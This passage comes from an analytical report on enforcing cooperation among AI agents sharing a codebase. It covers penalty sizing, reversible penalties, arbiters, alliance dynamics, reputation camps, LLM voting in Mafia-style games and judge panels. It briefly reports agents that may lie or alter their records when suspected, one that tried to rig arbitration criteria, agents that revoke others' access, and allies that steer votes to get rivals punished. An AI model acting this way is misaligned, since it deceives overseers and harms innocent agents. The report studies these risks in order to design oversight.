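Waiting before responding gives time for a second log entry, a correction or an explanation to arrive. If the suspected agent is guilty, though, another module may be lost each day. The owner can reduce that risk by temporarily stopping the agent from changing other companies' files, but this slows down an agent that may be innocent. The owner should also extend any deadline the delay affects, given how GPT-5.2 behaved when time was running out.

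None of Payne's players volunteered that an escalation was accidental, so the owner has to ask before replying. A neutral question about what the agent did and what instructions it had is safer than an accusation, since Mao and colleagues found that falsely accused agents often damaged their own correct work. Asking takes time and warns a guilty agent, which may lie or alter its records, so the owner should save a copy of the records first and check the answer against them.

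Agents can keep a mistaken punishment from escalating by imposing penalties smaller than the harm they received. If every agent responds with half the harm, a mistaken penalty of 4 units provokes replies of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 4. If they respond in full, the exchange never ends. If they respond with 120%, the tenth reply is about six times the original penalty. Half is a sensible fraction because it leaves a margin in case agents overestimate the harm. If each perceives the harm as 50% greater than it was, each reply is three-quarters of the actual harm and the total rises to 12 units, but the exchange still dies out.

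Smaller penalties can be too weak to deter. In the worked case, deterring a defection that gained the culprit 5 units took a penalty of about 7. If the defection did 10 units of harm, a 7-unit penalty would deter it and still be smaller than the harm. If it did only 4 units of harm, no penalty could do both unless the owner also took away the culprit's gain, which would lower the necessary penalty to about 2 units.

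**Reversible penalties.** The owner can suspend an account instead of deleting it, set an agent's changes aside instead of discarding them, and hold a forfeited deposit until someone has reviewed the case. In the worked case, 47% of the agents named in the log are innocent, so a good review would reverse many penalties. The review can't restore lost working time, and guilty agents will sometimes persuade the reviewer to lift their penalties. If a third of them succeeded while every innocent agent got its deposit back, the deposit would have to rise from 7 units to more than 10 to deter as well as before.

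A penalty that expires automatically stops a feud even if nobody finds out who started it. A shared end date also lets both sides resume cooperation without either having to go first. But a defector can wait out the penalty. If access to the codebase is worth 1 unit a day to an agent, a suspension has to last about a week for the agent to lose 7 units. The agents should know when the penalty ends but not when their dealings end, because Chupilkin's agents always ended up fighting when they knew the latter in advance.

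**A human or neutral arbiter.** Many of the agents in Anthropic's experiment asked for a human, who could have changed the incompatible instructions. The main drawback is the time and attention this takes. The log in the worked case gets about one entry a week, which one person could handle, but a platform with a thousand such codebases would get about 135 a day. A language model could decide the routine cases and pass the rest to a person. The owner should choose the arbiter and the criteria before any dispute, because agents that negotiate these during a dispute may try to rig the result, as the Rust agent did.

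An arbiter is of little use if the agents can act against each other before it decides. The owner should therefore prevent agents from revoking each other's access or stopping each other's programs. An agent under real attack would then depend on the owner to intervene, so a person or an automatic safeguard must be able to respond at any hour.

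## Keeping the enforcing agents in agreement

An arbiter can settle a dispute only between agents that have to obey it. Agents without one can protect themselves by forming an alliance to punish whoever defects against any of them. Suppose agents B, C and D form an alliance in the codebase. If A destroys B's module and only B refuses to help A in return, A loses 3 units, but it takes a loss of about 7 to deter a defection worth 5. If all three refuse, A loses 9. If one of them stays out, A loses only 6, which is not enough to deter it.

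### Why allies fail to act together

Allies may reach different conclusions about who defected. Suppose B, C and D keep separate logs, with independent errors at the rates in the worked case. After A defects, all three allies record A as the defector 37% of the time (0.72³), and none of them do 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, about 60%, their logs conflict. A shared log prevents this, but the allies may still require different levels of certainty. When the log lists A as the defector, A is 53% likely to be guilty, which is enough for an ally that acts above 50% but not for one that needs 80%.

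Each ally would also rather leave the punishing to others. Refusing to help A saves an ally 1 unit now, but the ally may lose A's help later and face retaliation. Suppose punishing A leaves an ally 1 unit worse off overall, one punisher is enough to deter A in future, and deterring A is worth 3 units to every ally. An ally then gains by punishing only if the chance that nobody else will is above one-third. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all allies punish with the same probability, that chance is exactly one-third.

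Doubt about A's guilt makes the problem worse. If A is only 53% likely to be guilty, and punishing an innocent agent achieves nothing, then punishing A is worth 1.6 units on average instead of 3. The table shows how often nobody punishes A.

| | 3 allies | 10 allies |
|---|---|---|
| A is certainly guilty | 19% | 30% |
| A is 53% likely to be guilty | 50% | 60% |

Finally, an ally that wants to avoid the burden of punishing can say that the evidence was too weak, and the others can't easily distinguish this from honest caution. If they penalize every ally that stays out, they also penalize the careful ones. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a threshold for the probability of guilt and calculating that probability from a shared record.

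An experiment on people shows how doubt weakens enforcement in a network. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, put 384 students into groups of 12. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to everyone they were linked to. They could see their neighbours' last five actions. Some could also cut links or propose new ones, with 9% of pairs able to change their link each round in "slow" networks and 50% in "fast" ones. In half the groups, the computer reversed 15% of all actions, so players couldn't be sure whether a neighbour had meant to defect.

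| | Slow, accurate | Slow, uncertain | Fast, accurate | Fast, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all possible pairs that were linked and chose to cooperate | 25.5% | 14.4% | 28.5% | 19.8% |
| How often players with a good record chose to defect | 14% | 33% | 16% | 30% |

(A good record means at least four cooperative actions in the last five rounds.)

With uncertain reputations, players responded less to their neighbours' past defections. They also became more likely to defect for a given number of defecting neighbours, although this was statistically clear only in the fast networks. Players with good records, who could expect others to attribute a defection to chance, also defected more, and this increase was statistically clear in both kinds of network.

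In the fast networks, players were also slower to cut links with frequent defectors, and initial cooperators no longer tended to cluster together. Forgiveness worked better in Fudenberg and colleagues' two-player games. In a network, an agent's leniency also keeps a defector connected to the group, so other agents may have to deal with that defector too.

### How a quarrel divides a population

Allies that disagree about a suspect may turn against each other. Social psychologists describe this with balance theory, which goes back to Fritz Heider. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025) gives its rules: a friend's friend is a friend, an enemy's enemy is a friend, and an enemy's friend is an enemy. If friendship and enmity are mutual, these rules also make a friend's enemy an enemy.

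The relations among three agents are balanced if their product is +1, counting each friendly relation as +1 and each hostile one as −1. If a faulty log entry has turned A and C against each other, while B is on good terms with both, the product is (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1, so the relations are unbalanced.

The assessment rule determines what happens next. Under stern judging, an agent earns a good label only by helping good agents and refusing to help bad ones. The table shows three ways the quarrel could develop if all three agents watch every interaction.

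| First event | Next event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B helps C, so A labels B bad | A refuses B, so B labels A bad | A is against B and C |
| C refuses A, so B labels C bad | B refuses C, so C labels B bad | C is against A and B |
| C helps B, so A labels C good | A helps B, so C labels A good | All three are on good terms |

All three outcomes are balanced, and no agent misapplies the rule. The order of events determines whether B sides with A, sides with C, or sees them reconciled.

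Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024) prove in *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs* that in larger groups where everyone watches every interaction, opinions under stern judging stop changing only once all relations are balanced. This means that either everyone is on good terms or the population has split into two hostile camps. From that state, one mistaken label can move at most one agent, the one that made the mistake, to the other camp.

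A move in either direction is equally likely, so if mistakes are rare, every possible division is equally common in the long run. Ten agents can divide in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and only one of these has everyone on good terms. About 66% of these are splits of five against five or six against four. The camps can stay divided without any lasting grievance because there are far more ways to be divided than united.

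Changing the rule in one case prevents the split. If observers let a good agent keep its label after it helps a bad one, large populations almost always end up on good terms. In the first row of the table, A would still have considered B good after B helped C.

*Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad* (Le, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compares a population where every agent is sometimes lenient with one where some agents are always lenient and the rest never are. When every agent is lenient with probability p, the camps disappear once the number of agents times p is well above 1. For 100 agents, being lenient one time in ten is probably enough, while ten agents would need to be lenient considerably more often. If instead half of 100 agents were always lenient and the other half never were, the simulations imply camps of roughly 78 and 22. An owner who can change every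 agent's instructions should therefore prefer making them all occasionally lenient to making a few always lenient.

An even stricter rule, called judging, produces more camps. An agent with a bad reputation can't improve it by refusing to help another bad agent, so an enemy's enemy may remain an enemy. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) calls this weak balance, which allows any number of mutually hostile groups. In *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (Bae, Shimada and Baek, 2025), judging led to one very large camp and several small ones.

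Here too, the agent that makes a mistake is the one that changes camps. If an agent in a camp of ten wrongly labels a friend bad, it has a one-in-ten chance of ending up alone. If it wrongly labels an outsider good, it may end up alone or join the outsider's camp. Agents that make more mistakes should therefore change camps more often, but the model doesn't test this because it gives every agent the same error rate.

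*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) gives agents different error rates but measures their payoffs, not whether they split into camps. Under the judging norm, error-prone agents earned less. They considered more of the others good and helped them more, but received hardly any more help in return.

All these populations consisted of simple programs that followed a fixed rule. Language-model agents apply rules less consistently, which might prevent stable camps from forming but would also create new disagreements.

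### Groups that share information only internally

Agents can also disagree because they get their information from different sources. Suppose five of the ten agents in the codebase rely on one reputation service and the other five on another. Agents within each group have the same opinions, but the two services may rate the same agent differently.

*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models this situation in a donation game. Each group has one observer, which watches interactions everywhere but shares its opinions only with its own group. All players use the same assessment rule for insiders and outsiders. Favouritism can still arise, whereas in Masuda's model of group reputations, using the same rule for both prevents it.

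The table gives the results of their approximate formulas when half of all interactions are within a group and observers assign the wrong label 1% of the time.

| Rule | Help for own group | Help for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring (helping is good, refusing is bad) | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing (only refusing a good agent is bad) | 99% | 97% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |

The punishment dilemma now arises between groups, because a refusal that looks justified to an agent's own group can look like a defection to another. Under stern judging, helping can also look wrong to outsiders, so they end up as likely to consider the agent good as bad. Members of each group don't notice a problem because they all agree with one another.

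Simple standing almost eliminates the favouritism, but with b = 3 and c = 1 it is stable only if more than two-thirds of interactions are within a group. Otherwise an agent does better by helping everyone, including defectors. It would be safer to connect the two services so that each agent's record is the same everywhere.

### How language models decide whom to expel

Experiments with social-deduction games show how language models reach a verdict together. In Mafia, one such game, a few players secretly work against the rest. Every day, the players all vote to expel someone, and every night the hidden players eliminate an innocent player. The innocent players win if they expel all the hidden players.

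In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) analysed 7,416 such games, almost all between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Players wrote statements simultaneously, spoke in turn, or voted without discussion. The table shows whom they expelled on the first day of their first games, before they had any experience to draw on.

| Discussion | Games | Innocent player expelled | Expected from random votes |
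|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous statements | 23 | 10 (43%) | 81% |
| None | 25 | 18 (72%) | 82% |
| Speaking in turn | 23 | 22 (96%) | 81% |

The results without discussion and with turn-taking could be due to chance, but the advantage of simultaneous statements is clear. In 40 further games with new roles, players expelled an innocent about 40% of the time after simultaneous statements and 90% after speaking in turn.

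Simultaneous statements helped because 91% of innocent players said they were innocent, while only 30% of the hidden players did, so silence on the subject was a useful clue. When players spoke in turn, the hidden ones could copy what they heard. Only 2% of them claimed innocence if nobody had done so before them, but 39% did after three others had.

Turn-taking also drew attention to whoever spoke first. In the full set of games, 49% of later statements named the first speaker, compared with 18% for the corresponding player when statements were simultaneous. The group expelled first speakers 1.66 times as often as chance would predict, although most were innocent. Votes in which at least three-quarters of the players chose the same target were about equally common in both formats. After simultaneous statements, the target of those votes was a hidden player 2.5 times as often as chance would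 predict, but after turn-taking the rate was hardly better than chance. A large majority is therefore weak evidence of guilt if the voters heard each other first.

Experience didn't improve the verdicts. After each game, players wrote strategy notes for the next one. Within two or three games, most innocent players stopped announcing their innocence, and the clue disappeared. In a test with 16 players, groups with notes from 60 games mostly did worse than groups with no notes.

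The votes were public, and players who had correctly voted against a hidden opponent were more likely to be its next victim. This doesn't prove that the votes caused the attacks, but agents in an alliance may also have reason to fear retaliation if they vote against a dangerous suspect. A secret ballot would protect them, but it would also hide the votes of members that always protect each other.

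Better models are better at choosing a target. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models in Werewolf, a similar game with two werewolves among six players. As villagers, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their votes for a werewolf, compared with about 40% expected from random voting. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, cast 16%. These figures count individual votes, so the share of innocent players expelled could be higher or lower than the share of wrong votes.

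Poor instructions can undo some of this skill. GPT-5-mini wrote itself a strategy guide that recommended voting for someone just to see who would defend them. In games between copies of GPT-5-mini, the guide reduced the villagers' share of correct votes from 68% to 48%.

Models also follow each other when there is no guilt to discover. In two other games in *SocialGym*, players had no hidden roles and voted each other out. After one player called for a vote against a named target, 65% of the others' votes went to that target, compared with 24% expected by chance. An agent in an alliance could probably get a competitor punished just by proposing it first.

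Many votes rest on weak evidence. In *SocialGrid* (2026), where agents tried to find impostors among their crewmates, 63% of votes relied on superficial cues such as "erratic movement". On average, 43% of votes were correct, but this fell to 33% when the agent acknowledged that it had little evidence. An alliance should let agents abstain in that situation.

An agent's vote can contradict its stated opinion. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) includes a game in which a detective, Diana, had learned that Bob was the hidden opponent and said so. The third player, Alice, wrote that she was leaning towards believing Diana but then voted against her, and Diana lost by two votes to one.

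These games are harsher than a well-run alliance would be. Mafia requires an expulsion every day even when nobody has useful evidence, and the players have no log to consult, so the expulsion rates are a poor estimate of how often agents in a codebase would punish an innocent agent. The effect of speaking order seems more likely to carry over to a codebase because it doesn't depend on the rules of the game.

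### How states attribute cyberattacks jointly

Governments usually decide individually whether to join in blaming another state for a cyberattack, rather than taking a formal vote. In February 2018, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all blamed Russia for NotPetya, malware that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world the year before.

Governments mostly publish technical evidence, such as malware descriptions, network addresses and the attackers' methods. They usually withhold the intelligence that links an attack to a particular organization, because publishing it could reveal how they obtained it. Close allies share more of this intelligence privately. Other governments may have to decide whether to trust a conclusion they can't check, so six governments that sign a statement may not have each investigated the attack independently.

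If some governments won't sign, the others can go ahead with a weaker coalition. In July 2021, the United States and the United Kingdom blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for break-ins through Microsoft's Exchange email software. The European Union said only that the attacks had come from Chinese territory. NATO acknowledged that some members had blamed China but did not do so itself, and no joint sanctions followed.

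Requiring everyone's agreement can also cause long delays. EU sanctions need the support of every member government. The EU sanctioned the Russian military unit behind NotPetya in July 2020, three years after the attack. But part of the delay was because the EU had no legal framework for such sanctions until 2019.

AI agents could borrow the idea of letting convinced allies act while the others stay out. The allies that stay out would also need to promise not to treat the punishment as a defection. Without that promise, the alliance could split in the same way as A, B and C.

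### Unanimity, majority or a designated judge

Alternatively, the allies can agree in advance to accept a joint verdict. Suppose three judges examine each accusation, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time, whether the accused is guilty or innocent. The alliance could require all three to agree, follow the majority, or let one designated judge decide.

| Rule | Innocent agent convicted | Guilty agent acquitted | Probability of guilt after a conviction |
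|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% | 99% |
| Majority | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% | 10.4% | 91% |
| Designated judge | 20% | 20% | 82% |

The last column assumes that the accused agent was identified from the log, which makes the agent 53% likely to be guilty, and that the judges use evidence other than the log.

Unanimity protects innocent agents best but acquits almost half of the guilty ones. To deter a defection worth 5 units, the alliance would need a penalty of about 14 units under unanimity, compared with 8 under majority rule and 9 with a designated judge. Unanimity also lets one judge block every conviction, which is a problem if that judge is friendly with the accused.

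Majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a designated judge, but needs three investigations instead of one. A designated judge is faster and avoids disagreement, but a dishonest agent has to mislead only that judge. For minor penalties that the alliance can reverse, one judge may be good enough. For permanent exclusion, the extra protection unanimity gives innocent agents is probably worth the additional acquittals of guilty ones.

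Having several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so a log entry or false accusation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. Suppose each of three copies still errs 20% of the time, but they always give the same answer in half of all cases and err independently in the other half. The copies then convict an innocent agent 10.4% of the time under unanimity (half of 20% plus half of 0.8%), which is 13 times the rate for independent judges, and 15.2% of the time under majority rule. If the copies always agreed, all three rules would have the same error rate of 20%.

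Copies don't always agree, as the inconsistent answers in Jensen and colleagues' tests showed. Asking several copies can average out this variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Using models from different developers should help, though they may share some errors because they learned from similar text. The judges should write down their verdicts before seeing each other's, because Huang and Xiao's players did badly when they spoke in turn. At least one judge should also have evidence from outside the shared log, such as the agents' transcripts.

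The alliance can measure how independent its judges are by testing them on old cases where it knows who was guilty. Two independent judges with 20% error rates would both be wrong in 4% of cases, while two of the partly dependent copies would both be wrong in 12%. If a panel of three such copies must be unanimous to convict, adding a fourth would lower the rate of wrongful convictions only from 10.4% to 10.1%.
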